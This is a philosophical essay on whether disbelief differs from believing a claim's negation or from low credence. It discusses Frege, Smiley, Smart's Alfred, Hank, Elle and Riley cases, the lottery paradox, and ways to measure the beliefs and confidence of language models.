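# Whether disbelief is distinct from low credence, and how to elicit it from AI systems

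## Belief, disbelief, suspension and credence

Disbelief is the attitude of rejecting a claim. Epistemologists usually list it with belief and suspension of judgment as one of the stances a person can take on a question, though many treat it as just the belief that the claim is false. The topic now has practical importance because researchers test what large language models hold true and false. Those tests rely largely on the models' answers, and a "no" can mean that the model rejects a claim or only that it considers the claim unlikely.

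Suppose a researcher asks a model three questions. Is Sydney the capital of Australia? Is the city of Veldrasund in Norway? Will a fair coin, tossed ten times tomorrow, come up heads every time? The model answers "no" to all of them. Its training text contained ample evidence that Sydney is not the capital. The researcher made up Veldrasund, and nothing in the training text bears on its location. The chance of ten heads is 1 in 1,024, so "no" is a reasonable short answer to the third question, but nobody has grounds to rule the run out.

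*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a way to sort such cases. A statement is true for a model if its probability, given what the model acquired in training, reaches a threshold. It is false if the probability of its negation reaches a threshold, and neither if both probabilities fall short. Low probability is therefore not enough to make a statement false unless its negation has enough support. The statement about Sydney is false, and the one about Veldrasund is neither. The coin statement is harder to classify because the result depends on the threshold. The probability of something other than ten heads is about 0.999, so the statement is false under a threshold of 0.99 and neither under one of 0.9999.

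A "no" is a denial, which is a speech act, and people can perform speech acts without having the matching attitude. An actor can deny a murder on stage without disbelieving the accusation. A model may also decline to answer, which gives no verdict on the claim.

Language models distinguish between saying a sentence and sincerely asserting it. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, gave 12 models sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", which sound absurd as sincere statements although both halves could be true. The models accepted these sentences far more often when the speaker was only reading the first half aloud from a school worksheet. Acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points with step-by-step reasoning and 40 without, whereas the same change of setting made a difference of 6 and 15 points, respectively, for an ordinary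 coherent sentence. But the models did not reach these judgments by working out what the speaker believed. Their judgments about which states of mind could lie behind a sentence did not match what the same models would say in those states, and the reasoning of some models named G. E. Moore, the philosopher who discovered the puzzle, in more than 89% of cases. A model's ability to talk sensibly about belief is therefore weak evidence of what lies behind its own "no".

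### The basic terms

A claim (philosophers say "proposition") is what a declarative sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same claim. The negation of a claim p, written not-p, is the claim that p is not so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* treats a claim as a set of possible situations and its negation as the set of all the others, so exactly one of the two is true.

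A passer-by who sees people eating in a restaurant believes the claim that it is open tonight. To believe something is roughly to take it to be the case, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), and the passer-by need not be thinking about it at the time. Her friend, who has read "closed on Mondays" on the door of what he thinks is the same restaurant, disbelieves the claim, meaning that he rejects it. A third person has found two websites that disagree about the opening hours and has left the question open. He suspends judgment, which *Being neutral* (2021) notes is also commonly called withholding judgment or being agnostic.

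A tourist who has never heard of the restaurant has no attitude to the claim. Smart's *Disbelief Is a Distinct Doxastic Attitude* describes two ways this can happen. A person may never have considered the claim; Smart's example is the claim that Socrates died before all living dogs were born. Or a person may be unable to understand it, like a layman leafing through an advanced physics textbook.

Credence is a degree of confidence in a claim p, written Cr(p), on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks the restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed has a credence of 0.75 that it is open, and on the usual account should pay at most 75 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is open and nothing if it is closed. A credence of 0 means certainty that the claim is false, not the lack of an opinion.

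The distinction between suspending judgment and having no attitude needs defending, because in both cases the person believes neither p nor not-p. In *Suspended Judgment*, Friedman (2013) argues that lacking both beliefs is not enough for suspension. Her great-grandparents had no belief either way about whether Google Chrome is better than Firefox, but they did not suspend judgment about it. Adding the requirement that the person has thought about the question does not solve the problem. A reader might start to consider whether Friedman's mother once sat on a jury, get called away by a plumber, and forget about it. He has thought about the question and believes neither answer, but he has not suspended judgment. Friedman concludes that suspension requires an attitude that represents one's being undecided.

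Guilielmo disagrees in *Suspended Judgement Rebooted*, arguing that suspension involves no commitment and is only failing to reach a judgment as a direct result of examining the question. The interrupted reader presumably does not suspend judgment on this account either, since the plumber ended his inquiry. The two accounts differ over what suspension is, but both require more than an absence of belief, so a model with no information about Veldrasund does not suspend judgment merely by lacking an opinion.

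### Three attitudes or a scale

The oldest way to organise these states is to say that a person considering a claim accepts it, rejects it or stays neutral. In the standard formal version, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent believes p when she believes p but not its negation, disbelieves p when she believes not-p but does not believe p, and suspends judgment when she believes neither. This makes disbelief the same as belief in the negation by definition. It also counts the tourist as suspending judgment, which Friedman objects to. Smart's version instead describes disbelief as full rejection and leaves the tourist outside the scheme.

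Neither version captures how strongly someone believes or disbelieves something. The textbook chapter *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief* illustrates this with a physicist who believes that nuclear fusion is a viable energy source and that her car will stop when she brakes. She bets her life on the brakes every morning but would not bet it on fusion. When she later reads about new difficulties in reactor design, she still believes that fusion is viable, but less firmly, and a scheme of three attitudes cannot record the change. Disbelief also varies in strength. Someone can reject both a rumour about a colleague and the claim that the Earth is flat without being equally sure that each is false.

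The graded view replaces the three categories of belief, disbelief and suspension with credences. For a coherent agent, the credences in a claim and its negation sum to one. This view handles the physicist's case easily, but it does not settle where on the scale rejection begins, or whether it begins at any particular point. Someone with a credence of 0.5 may have balanced evidence, or may have had no evidence and picked the middle.

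### Three questions that run together

Much of the confusion about disbelief comes from treating several questions as one.

One question is whether disbelieving a claim is the same as believing its negation. Many epistemologists assume so, often in a parenthesis. Smart holds that rejection is a separate attitude. To get evidence on this from a model, a researcher needs to elicit its responses to the claim and to the negation separately, since a researcher who computes the second from the first has assumed the answer.

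Another question is whether disbelief is just suspension that leans towards "no". Friedman allows that a person can suspend judgment while favouring one side. A detective may think the butler is probably innocent and still keep him on the list of suspects, whereas a detective who disbelieved that the butler was guilty would cross him off. A test that offers only "true" and "false" cannot separate these states, because both detectives would answer "false" to "The butler is guilty".

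The Lockean thesis identifies belief with credence above some threshold and disbelief with credence below a matching low one. People hesitate to accept this because one can have a credence of 0.001 in getting ten heads from ten coin tosses and still regard the matter as open until the last coin lands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the same intuition about a lottery ticket. Some people find it natural to say that a rational holder does not believe the ticket will lose, even at a confidence of 0.9999.

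The answers need not go together. Someone can consistently hold that disbelieving p is just believing not-p, and also deny that either is a matter of credence.

### In what sense a model could disbelieve

Whether a language model can be in any of these states depends on what belief is. Representationalists look for a stored representation of the claim that plays the role of a belief in reasoning and planning. Dispositionalists look at patterns of actual and potential behaviour, such as assenting to the claim, relying on it and being surprised when it turns out false. Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett hold that a system has beliefs if attributing beliefs and desires to it captures its behaviour well. Dennett accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated chess program would qualify. Functionalists define belief by its causes and effects. A capable language model plausibly has beliefs on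 the interpretationist view, but this is more doubtful on the representationalist view.

Some philosophers add that a state counts as a belief only if being false makes it defective. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) start from this condition in *Are Language Models Rational?*. If I imagine that I am the head chef of a French restaurant, there is nothing wrong with my imagining something false, but believing it would be a mistake. In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a mass of text. Its internal states succeed if they improve these predictions. Even if the model builds up a picture of the world, that picture is subject to the same standard, so a false but simpler picture that predicted the text better would not be defective. A purely pre-trained model therefore has no beliefs,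 even if it represents the world.

Later training can change this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model to earn higher ratings. If the raters reward truthfulness, truth becomes part of the internal states' function, and representations can become beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues think that a camera feed could have the same effect, as could training on text that someone selected because it was true, but not on text that merely happens to be true. They acknowledge the weakness that raters reward what they believe to be true. A camera likewise captures only how things appear, but human eyes have the same limitation.

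The argument makes it plausible that the chatbots people use have beliefs. It also implies that whether a state is a belief depends on its purpose, and hence on how the model came about. Two models could therefore give identical answers to every question even if only one of them had beliefs, and testing their answers would not show which one did.

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, defend three claims about credence. Their semantic claim is that researchers who write that a model is 75% confident generally mean it literally. Researchers support such statements with measurements, as they would for any matter of fact. The statements cannot be shorthand for next-token probabilities, because they concern films or capitals and not just which word comes next. They also do more than report useful numbers. Researchers say that they want honest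 models, and they worry that a model could produce well-calibrated figures by imitating a well-calibrated person. That worry makes sense only if the model has a confidence of its own to be honest about.

The metaphysical claim is that such credences plausibly exist but the evidence is inconclusive. A model's own reports of confidence are weak evidence, because training on human writing would produce them even if the model had no credences. A more promising argument is that credences best explain certain abilities, such as navigating a simulated space described in text, but statistical patterns in language might also explain these abilities. Researchers can also train a classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. Keeling and Street reply that a state can carry information about truth without being belief-like, as desires would if their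 strength happened to correlate with the truth.

Their epistemic claim is that even if models have credences, the usual measurements may miss them. A single reported figure is randomly sampled, so it could have been different. Asking repeatedly is better. If a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 runs out of 100, one might infer a credence of about 0.95. But the spread of answers depends on settings the user chooses, especially "temperature", which controls how random the output is. Neutral settings remove that distortion, but nobody has explained why the frequencies should then reflect a credence.

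The last option is to use the probabilities the model assigns to its possible replies. These are probabilities of tokens, so they have to be converted into a credence in a claim. One can add up the probabilities of "yes" and its synonyms and divide by the total for "yes" and "no" together, which is essentially how Hofweber and colleagues define a model's credence. Keeling and Street object that "probably", "unlikely" and "unsure" also express attitudes to the claim, and this calculation leaves them out. This is their most serious objection for anyone interested in disbelief, because the omitted replies include the ones that would reveal suspension.

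More recent evidence from Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, bears on some of these doubts. They asked each model 16 differently worded questions about each of 1,500 cases, 500 in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the hidden-role party game Werewolf, and forecasts of social-science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They then inferred a single number per case from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the actual responses correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the best models, one stated probability, even with the randomness of a single sample, gave over 90% of the predictive power of the full set of answers. Inferring two numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve the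 predictions.

That supports using reported confidence as a measurement, at least in strong models; the weaker ones were much less coherent. We can learn less about disbelief from the study, because every case came with relevant information (a patient's data, a game transcript, a description of an experiment), so there was always something to be more or less confident about. None of the cases resembled the question about Veldrasund.

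Smolin and Wilder do not claim to have shown that models have beliefs, and they grant that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models do. The same attitude works for disbelief. Saying that a model disbelieves a claim can mean that it denies the claim under different wordings, answers questions about the negation consistently with that denial, and makes decisions as if the claim were false. Researchers can check for this pattern without settling whether there is a mind behind it. If the model says "no" when asked whether Veldrasund is in Norway, and "no" again when asked whether it is false that Veldrasund is in Norway, neither answer is good evidence of disbelief.

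## Is disbelieving a claim the same as believing its negation?

Some epistemologists assume that disbelieving a claim is the same as believing its negation. Smart lists Michael Bergmann and Michael Pace, who explain "disbelieving p" as believing p to be false, and Jack Spencer, who stipulates the equivalence. Several others switch between the two phrases without comment. Friedman calls the equivalence a "fairly standard assumption" and notes an odd consequence. Philosophers usually introduce suspension as a third attitude, after belief and disbelief, but if disbelief is a kind of belief, suspension is only the second.

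The assumption that disbelieving a claim is the same as believing its negation is attractive because it is simple. Any account of the mind already needs belief, and it needs negative claims for people to believe. A man who reads "closed on Mondays" on a restaurant's door on a Monday believes that the restaurant is not open tonight. It is hard to see what we would add by saying that he also has a second attitude, rejection, toward the claim that it is open.

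The view that disbelieving a claim means believing its negation has to be adjusted for negative claims. As stated, it implies that someone who rejects "The restaurant is not open" believes that it is not the case that the restaurant is not open. People rarely think in double negatives, and Smart points out that children surely go through a stage where they can reject a negative statement but cannot yet follow a double negative. Smart therefore takes the most charitable version of the view, which is that to disbelieve a claim is to believe some claim that contradicts it, formed by either adding or removing a "not". This is the negation view, and the rival view is that rejection is an attitude in its own right.

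### Frege's argument and Smiley's answer

The classic argument for the negation view comes from Gottlob Frege's *Negation* (1919). Frege asked whether answering "yes" to a question and answering "no" involve two different ways of judging or only one. For Frege, to judge is to acknowledge that something is true. If there is only one way of judging, a person who answers "no" acknowledges that the claim's negation is true.

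Frege tested both options on an argument about a murder. If the accused was not in Berlin when the victim died, he is not the murderer. The answer to "Was he in Berlin?" is no. So he is not the murderer.

If the "no" means that the speaker judges it true that the accused was not in Berlin, then the second step affirms the if-clause of the first, and the conclusion follows by modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "if A then B" and A to B. Suppose instead that the "no" is a special act of rejecting the claim that he was in Berlin. The claim in the second step is then "he was in Berlin", which is not the if-clause, so modus ponens does not apply. We also cannot move the act of rejection into the if-clause, because someone who says "if he was not in Berlin" is not rejecting anything and may have no idea where he was. The "not" in the if-clause must therefore be part of the claim.

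Frege concluded that negation is part of the claim being judged and that a separate act of rejection is superfluous. Logic needs assertion and the word "not" in either case, so treating rejection as a second way of judging adds a third element and an extra rule of inference. Frege holds that we must make do with one way of judging if we can.

Timothy Smiley replied in 1996 that the reasoning about Berlin is valid but need not be treated as modus ponens. A logician who recognises rejection can add a rule: from "if not-p, then not-q" and the rejection of p, one may reject q. Frege's only remaining argument is that doing without rejection is more economical, but an extra primitive is worth having if it serves a purpose the others don't.

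*Rejection and valuations* (Incurvati and Smith, 2009) uses an artificial English, borrowed from Smiley, in which each utterance puts forward a content and then gives a verdict on it, as in "It is warm? No!". In the paper's notation, +P is the acceptance of a content P and −P is its rejection. +P and −P express different attitudes to the same content, while +P and +not-P express the same attitude to different contents. So "no" is a force marker, which shows what the speaker is doing with the content, and "not" changes the content itself.

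Treating rejection as distinct from asserting a negation helps solve a problem that Rudolf Carnap raised in 1943. The usual rules of classical logic deal only with asserted sentences, and they are compatible with every sentence being true at once. A valid rule must never lead from truths to a falsehood, and it cannot do so if there are no falsehoods. The rules therefore do not guarantee that P and not-P cannot both be true, which is the least one expects of "not". Smiley's system excludes this case with a rule that goes from asserting not-P (+not-P) to rejecting P (−P). If every sentence were true, it would be correct to assert not-P and incorrect to reject P, so the rule would lead from a correct step to an incorrect one.

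Textor later objected that "no" also appears in if-clauses. A key for identifying trees might ask whether the tree is deciduous and continue, "If no, you need to go to step 4." The "no" in that instruction doesn't reject anything, so it seems that a person who answers "no" and follows the instruction can't be rejecting anything either. Otherwise the word would change its meaning partway through the argument. Incurvati and Smith (2012), in *Is 'no' a force-indicator?*, reply that the reasoning still works despite the change of meaning. Someone who rejects the claim that the tree is deciduous may go on to assert that it is not deciduous, then infer by modus ponens that they need to go to step 4. The word "and" also has two uses, since it can join two claims into one or link separate assertions.

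I think the reply works, but it also shows how little support Smiley's system gives to a separate attitude of disbelief. The reply relies on a rule that takes us from rejecting a claim to asserting its negation, and the system also has the converse rule. So although the two acts are different, anyone who reasons by these rules and performs one is entitled to perform the other. *The revival of rejective negation* (2000) accepts that Frege did not refute the idea that rejection is more basic than negation, but raises its own philosophical qualms about that idea.

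### Turning a claim down without asserting its negation

The rule that lets us infer a claim's negation from its rejection fails for many everyday uses of "no". Suppose someone asks a pollster whether X or Y will win the election, and the pollster answers, "No, X or Y or Z will win." She rejects the claim because she isn't willing to rule out Z, but she is not asserting that X and Y will both lose, which would mean predicting a win for Z. Incurvati and Schlöder (2017), in *Weak Rejection*, take this example from Paul Grice and add others. Asked whether there will be a seminar talk tomorrow, a person can say "No, not as far as I know." Asked whether the chair of logic is here, they can say "No, the position is still open", which does not mean that the chair is somewhere else.

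Incurvati and Schlöder call these weak rejections. A speaker who asserts a claim publicly commits to it. A speaker who weakly rejects the claim announces that she is not making that commitment, for whatever reason. A strong rejection also commits her to the negation. Weak rejection differs from having no attitude, because a person who has never considered the claim is also uncommitted to it but has not announced anything.

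Such a loose "no" can still be used in reasoning, as the election example shows. Suppose X and Y are the only socialists on the ballot. If neither of them wins, there will not be a socialist president. Will X or Y win? No, X or Y or Z will. Will there be a socialist president, then? Again the pollster should answer "no", meaning only that she cannot vouch for it. Frege's analysis does not fit this argument, because the pollster never asserted the if-clause, that neither X nor Y would win. The case for treating rejection as a separate act is better here than in the Berlin example, where assertion and negation could be enough.

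The formal semantics uses a set of ways things might be, each of which makes every claim true or false in the ordinary way. It is correct to assert a claim if it holds in all of them, and to reject it if it fails in at least one. For the pollster, X wins in some, Y in others and Z in the rest. She may reject "X or Y will win" because it fails where Z wins, and she may also reject "Neither X nor Y will win" because it fails where X wins. Rejecting both a claim and its negation is therefore coherent, but asserting and rejecting the same claim never is. The logic of asserted claims is still classical, and any rejection derived from assertions alone is a strong one.

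In *Weak Assertion*, Incurvati and Schlöder (2019) later extended the approach to the word "might", which they explain by a correspondingly weak kind of assertion.

Weak rejection matters for interpreting a "no", but it does not settle what disbelief is. The pollster has an open mind about the three candidates. If she has considered whether X or Y will win and remains neutral, she is suspending judgment, and she can still answer "no". Strong rejection, however, commits the speaker to the negation. To show that disbelief is a distinct attitude, one would need a person who fully rejects a claim and whose rejection is not the same as accepting its negation. Smart argues that such people exist and that an ordinary atheist is one of them.

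### Atheist Alfred

Alfred grows up in an isolated community that never mentions gods. He moves to a city, hears a street preacher, believes him and becomes a theist. Then he learns that many people do not believe in God, and he becomes an agnostic because he cannot tell who is right. Finally, a friend convinces him that evil is a serious problem for theism, and he becomes an atheist.

Smart describes how Alfred's attitude to the claim that God exists changes. At first Alfred has no attitude to the claim, because he has never heard of God. As a theist he believes it, as an agnostic he suspends judgment, and as an atheist he does neither. But on the negation view, belief and suspension are the only attitudes a person can take to a claim, so Alfred the atheist would have no attitude to it, just as when he had never heard of God. Smart finds this absurd and concludes that disbelief must be a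 third attitude.

An obvious objection is that Alfred now believes that God does not exist. Smart agrees, but replies that "God exists" and "God does not exist" are different objects of belief. Smart therefore calls this the Distinct Object Argument.

Alfred's credence gives the argument some further support. It is fairly high after he hears the preacher, falls when he becomes an agnostic, and falls again when he becomes an atheist. Even if he eventually becomes certain that there is no God, he still has a credence of 0 in the claim. Smart says it would be surprising if Alfred kept a credence in the claim but had no outright attitude to it.

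This shows that Alfred still has an attitude toward the claim. It is weaker evidence that he has a distinct attitude of rejection, because a credence of 0 is the same kind of state as a credence of 0.9. The comparison fits equally well with disbelief being the low end of a credence scale.

### Two replies

Smart considers two explanations of how believing that God does not exist could already be an attitude to the claim that God exists.

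One argument is that a claim is contained in its negation. "God does not exist" has "God exists" as a part, so a person who has an attitude to the whole also has one to the part. This has some plausibility. If an expert tells me that p and q are both true, and I believe her, I seem to believe p even if I never think about it separately.

Smart's first answer is that containment works in only one direction. Suppose Alfred reads a good defence of theism and returns to his faith. He now rejects the claim that God does not exist, but that claim is not part of what he believes, which is that God exists. Containment also gives the wrong results for connectives other than "and". Suppose I believe that if p then not-q. If believing a whole meant believing its parts, I would have to believe not-q, and then by the same reasoning q. The defender can say instead that a person who considers the whole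 merely has *some* attitude to each part. But then Alfred must have had some attitude to the claim that God exists while he was an atheist. It was not belief or suspension, and the negation view would lose its simplicity if it added a further attitude with no character of its own.

The other, more promising reply is that accepting not-p simply is rejecting p, just as a person who says "God does not exist" thereby denies that God exists. Smart objects that believing something means accepting it, so on the traditional picture a belief cannot also be a rejection. Each belief would have to be both an acceptance of one claim and a rejection of its opposite, and its object would be a pair of claims. In the speech example, Smart thinks the person performs two acts with one utterance, an assertion and a denial.

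Smart adds the harder case of dialetheists, philosophers who hold that some contradictions are true. For example, they hold that the sentence "This sentence is false" is both true and false, so they believe both the claim that it is true and the negation of that claim. If believing the negation were rejecting the claim, they would both accept and reject the same claim, which even dialetheists consider impossible. They also rely on rejection to explain disagreement. *A Paradox of Rejection* points out that two people who both accept a claim and its negation need not disagree about anything, so for a dialetheist disagreement means that one person accepts what the other rejects. A sceptic may doubt that anyone can knowingly believe a contradiction. Smart replies that most of us have discovered contradictory beliefs in ourselves and that they did not vanish at once, but admits that this argument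 is not conclusive.

I doubt that the objections defeat the second reply. Being someone's grandmother is a real relation, even though it consists entirely of being the mother of one of their parents. Likewise, disbelieving p could be a real relation to p that consists entirely of believing its negation. Alfred the atheist has that relation to the claim that God exists and Alfred the child does not, so they differ on the negation view too. Smart's argument needs the premise that an attitude to a claim must have that claim as its direct object, and a defender of the negation view has no reason to grant this for disbelief. A better test is whether anyone can disbelieve a claim without believing its negation.

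### Hank, Elle and Riley

Smart gives three examples of people who disbelieve a claim without believing its negation. The first is Hank, who wonders whether a dead woman called Brita was brave. She never faced danger or had any other chance to show courage or cowardice. Hank thinks that a statement can be true only if something makes it true, and that nothing about Brita's life settles the question. He therefore rejects both the claim that she was brave and the claim that she was not. On the negation view, his rejection of "Brita was brave" would be a belief that she was not brave, but he rejects that too.

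The example requires Hank to reason with an unusual logic. Smart adapts the case from Michael Dummett, who defended a view on which meaningful assertions can be neither true nor false. Hank can have the attitudes in question even if he is confused, as classical logicians will say he is. Smart asks us to imagine that Hank grew up in a cult that taught him to reason this way. It would be strange to insist that he secretly believes one of the two claims or is undecided about them.

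Elle, a student, comes across the sentence "Buffalo buffalo buffalo." She wonders whether it is true, works out what it means, and rejects the idea that it is true. Then she remembers a friend telling her that nonsense sentences cannot be true or false. The sentence sounds like nonsense to her, but she is not sure it is nonsense of that kind. So she disbelieves that the sentence is true and suspends judgment on whether it is false.

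This case does not require Elle to accept unorthodox logic, but I find it the weakest of the three. The negation of "The sentence is true" is "The sentence is not true", which may not be equivalent to "The sentence is false". Elle could therefore believe that the sentence is not true while leaving open whether it is false. Smart anticipates this and answers that Elle has no philosophical training and does not distinguish "not true" from "false". But she is wondering whether the sentence is neither true nor false, and I find it hard to see how she could do that without making the distinction.

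Riley tells a friend that he saw two Corvettes at a car show, a '65 and a '67, and that one of them was red. The friend asks which one, and Riley thinks back and says it was the '67. In accepting that option, he rejected the option that it was the '65. According to Smart, he did not also form the belief that the red car was not the '65, because that was not one of the options he was considering. He would form it immediately if asked. Smart thinks this is the most common way to disbelieve a claim without believing its negation, since many questions require a choice between positive alternatives. Similarly, a language model that picks one answer to a multiple-choice question passes over the others without producing their negations.

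How much Riley's case shows depends on what it takes to believe something. A dispositionalist can say that Riley does believe the red car was not the '65, since he would say so at once and would be surprised to find otherwise. Smart distinguishes having a belief that is not currently in mind from merely being ready to form one, and says Riley is merely ready to form this one. But someone who equates disbelief with believing the negation can then ask why Riley isn't also merely ready to reject the '65. He answered the friend's question by accepting that the car was the '67, and nothing he said or did shows that he also rejected the '65.

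The defender could also relax the negation view, so that disbelieving a claim means believing something incompatible with it. Riley's belief about the '67 would then be enough for disbelief. But the relaxed view is too broad, because a person can believe two claims without noticing that they are incompatible, and the view implies that she also disbelieves both.

If Smart is right about any of these cases, evidence works differently from how epistemologists usually describe it. A reliable witness who tells me that p gives me a reason to believe p and an equally strong reason against disbelieving it. The witness also gives me a reason against believing not-p, but only indirectly, and this reason may be weaker. Smart suggests, very tentatively, that someone with a lottery ticket might be justified in disbelieving that it will win but not in believing that it will lose.

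### Does the difference matter?

Nobody seems to have written a direct reply to Smart. The catalogue entry for Smart's paper records eight works that cite it but names only four, all on other subjects: two on how credences relate to beliefs, one on agnosticism and one on disagreement about logic. There are still good reasons to doubt the thesis, and some come from positions that Smart sets aside.

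One argument that disbelieving p is the same as believing not-p starts from an account of claims as sets of possible situations. On this account, p and not-not-p are the same set and hence the same claim, so the problem about double negatives does not arise. The sets for p and not-p are still different, but the account combines naturally with the view that believing is ruling situations out. On that view, disbelieving p means ruling out every situation in which p is true, and believing not-p means leaving open only situations in which p is false, so they are the same state. If Riley rules out the situations in which the '65 is the red one, he needs to do nothing more to believe that the '65 is not red.

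Smart dismisses the simple form of this account in a footnote as too problematic and unpopular to worry about. It does have a serious problem, because it treats all mathematical truths, which hold in every possible situation, as a single claim, so anyone who believes that 2 + 2 = 4 would count as believing every theorem. It also fits badly with how researchers question people and models, who respond to sentences and may treat two equivalent ones differently. But the account shows that Smart's argument depends on a fairly fine-grained view of what people believe.

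Another worry is that the dispute is merely verbal. In a short blog post, *Disbelief*, Pruss (2025) asks whether someone who believes p thereby disbelieves not-p, or whether she must believe not-not-p to do so. Pruss leaves open whether this is only a question about the word "disbelieves" or whether disbelief might be a primitive mental state on a par with belief.

In the comments, a reader points out that people sometimes believe contradictory things. Pruss suggests in response that perhaps disbelieving p requires both believing a claim that contradicts p and not believing p. This gives the negation view an answer to Smart's dialetheist, because someone who believes both a claim and its negation disbelieves neither, and so does not accept and reject the same claim. On this account, disbelief is not identical to any belief, since it also requires the absence of another belief, but it involves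 no new attitude of rejection. The suggestion does not help with Hank, who rejects both claims and believes neither.

I think the dispute about Alfred is mostly verbal. Everyone agrees that he believes that God does not exist, that he no longer believes that God exists, and that he is not undecided. They disagree only about whether to call his relation to the second claim a separate attitude. The dispute about Riley may be substantive, because one side thinks that he rejected the option he passed over and the other thinks that he only accepted the alternative. That is a question about how minds work, and settling it would take evidence, such as a difference in what people later remember or infer after rejecting a claim and after accepting its negation. Smart's examples do not supply any such evidence.

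The largest restriction on Smart's argument is that it excludes theories that reduce outright attitudes to credences. Smart sets these aside at the start as too radical a revision of the traditional picture. If one of them is true, the question is easy to answer. For example, on the Lockean thesis with thresholds of 0.95 for belief and 0.05 for disbelief, a coherent person disbelieves p exactly when she believes not-p, because her credences in the two sum to 1 (a credence of 0.03 in p means 0.97 in not-p).

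If disbelief is low credence and belief is high credence, a person with incoherent credences, such as 0.03 in p and 0.6 in not-p, could disbelieve p without believing its negation. Language models' answers to a claim and to its negation can fail to match in this way. But on this theory the mismatch is a fault in the credences, and it gives us no reason to think that disbelief is a separate attitude.

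## Is disbelief a low credence?

On the Lockean thesis, disbelief is a range of low credences. Given a threshold t above 0.5, a person believes p if their credence Cr(p) is at least t, disbelieves p if Cr(p) is at most 1 − t, and suspends judgment if Cr(p) lies in between. With t = 0.9, someone whose credence in rain tomorrow is 0.95 believes that it will rain, someone at 0.4 suspends judgment, and someone at 0.05 disbelieves it. Brössel and Eder call this the naive credal definition and reject it in *A Higher-Order Credal Account of Suspension (and Other Doxastic Attitudes)*.

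Treating disbelief as a low credence lets us describe how firm it is, which a scheme with only three attitudes does not. A little evidence for a rumour can raise someone's credence in it from 0.05 to 0.08 while she still disbelieves it, though less firmly.

If disbelieving p is the same as believing not-p, the lower threshold needs no separate defence, because coherent credences in the two sum to one. Someone who agrees with Smart that rejection is a distinct attitude could put the threshold elsewhere, such as at 0.02, so that rejecting a claim would take more confidence than accepting its negation. Any threshold will separate people who hardly differ. With t = 0.9 and a lower threshold of 0.1, a credence of 0.099 is disbelief and one of 0.101 is suspension, while people at 0.11 and 0.89 both suspend judgment even though they would bet on opposite sides.

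### The lottery

Suppose a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one will win. A ticket holder's credence that ticket 1 will win should be 0.001, far below the lower threshold of 0.1, so on the Lockean thesis she disbelieves that it will win. The same goes for every other ticket. She therefore disbelieves that any given ticket will win, while being certain that one of them will.

She also believes of each ticket that it will lose, and these beliefs together entail that no ticket will win. Under the thesis, she may not draw that conclusion. Her credence that tickets 1 to k will all lose is 1 − k/1,000. For the first 100 tickets this is 0.9, so she believes that they will all lose. For the first 101 it is 0.899, so she suspends judgment. For the first 900 it is 0.1, so she disbelieves that they will all lose, although she believes of each one that it will lose.

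Some philosophers accept this result. An author can believe every claim in her book and also believe that it contains a mistake. If she has a credence of 0.99 in each of 300 independent claims, her credence that they are all true is about 0.05. Andrew del Rio (2022), in *Suspending Belief in Credal Accounts*, lists cases like this among the usual reasons for introducing credences. Del Rio also thinks it rational to believe that ticket 635,782 in a fair million-ticket raffle will lose.

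The drawback is that beliefs can no longer serve freely as premises. Roger Clarke counts this role among the standard marks of belief in *Are Credences Different from Beliefs?* (Clarke and Staffel, 2022), an exchange with Julia Staffel. A ticket holder who puts all her beliefs about the lottery into one argument will reach a contradiction. To avoid it, she has to track how many uncertain premises she has used and how uncertain each one was. But then she is reasoning with her credences, and it is unclear what she gains by also calling some of them beliefs and disbeliefs.

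Raising the threshold avoids the contradiction only in smaller lotteries. At t = 0.9999, she suspends judgment about each of the 1,000 tickets, because its 0.001 chance of winning is above the lower threshold of 0.0001. But the contradiction returns in a lottery with 10,000 tickets. In general, it arises for any t below 1 in a lottery with at least 1/(1 − t) tickets.

A third response is that a low credence is not enough for disbelief. Raleigh observes in *Suspending is Believing* that a person who gives her lottery ticket almost no chance of winning can still reasonably be agnostic about whether it will win. This fits with people keeping their tickets until the draw.

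Smart suggests that a lottery ticket holder may disbelieve that she will win without believing that she will lose. The suggestion rests on the case of Coco, whose ticket has a minute chance of winning an enormous prize. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath propose that a person is justified in believing a claim only if it is rational for her to act as if it were true. Acting as if the ticket will lose would mean throwing it away, which would be foolish given the prize, so Coco is not justified in believing that it will lose. Smart thinks this principle cannot apply to disbelief, because people act on their beliefs about how the world is, and disbelief does not represent the world as being any particular way. On this view, Coco may disbelieve that her ticket will win, because she has overwhelming evidence against it.

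Smart offers this only as an illustration, and admits to being drawn to the reply that Coco's two attitudes are incoherent. The premise that nobody acts on a rejection is also doubtful. A detective who rejects the claim that the butler is guilty stops following him, even if she has not come to believe he is innocent. The suggestion also leaves half of the lottery problem unsolved, because the evidence against Coco's ticket is no better than the evidence against any other. If she may reject "my ticket will win", she may reject the same claim about each of the 1,000 tickets. Smart would then have to say that a person can reject A and reject B without being committed to rejecting "A or B". That is true of the pollster's loose "no", which only withholds a commitment, but Smart means full rejection.

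### Certainty as the threshold

Since every threshold below 1 fails for some lottery, a few philosophers set the threshold at 1. Belief is then credence 1, disbelief is credence 0, and any credence in between is suspension. del Rio (2022), in *Absence of evidence against belief as credence 1*, calls these the extreme views and cites Clarke and Daniel Greco as defenders of the view that belief is credence 1. On these views, a person with a credence of 0.001 that each ticket will win suspends judgment about every ticket. Clarke notes that a person with coherent credences will also have consistent beliefs.

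An obvious objection is that people believe and disbelieve many things without being certain. Greco answers that certainty depends on the context. He normally has a credence of 1 that the time is what his computer shows, but not when someone asks him to bet his life on it for a penny. Del Rio is not persuaded, because a person who refuses the bet can still believe that the time is what the computer shows, and does not seem to become agnostic about it.

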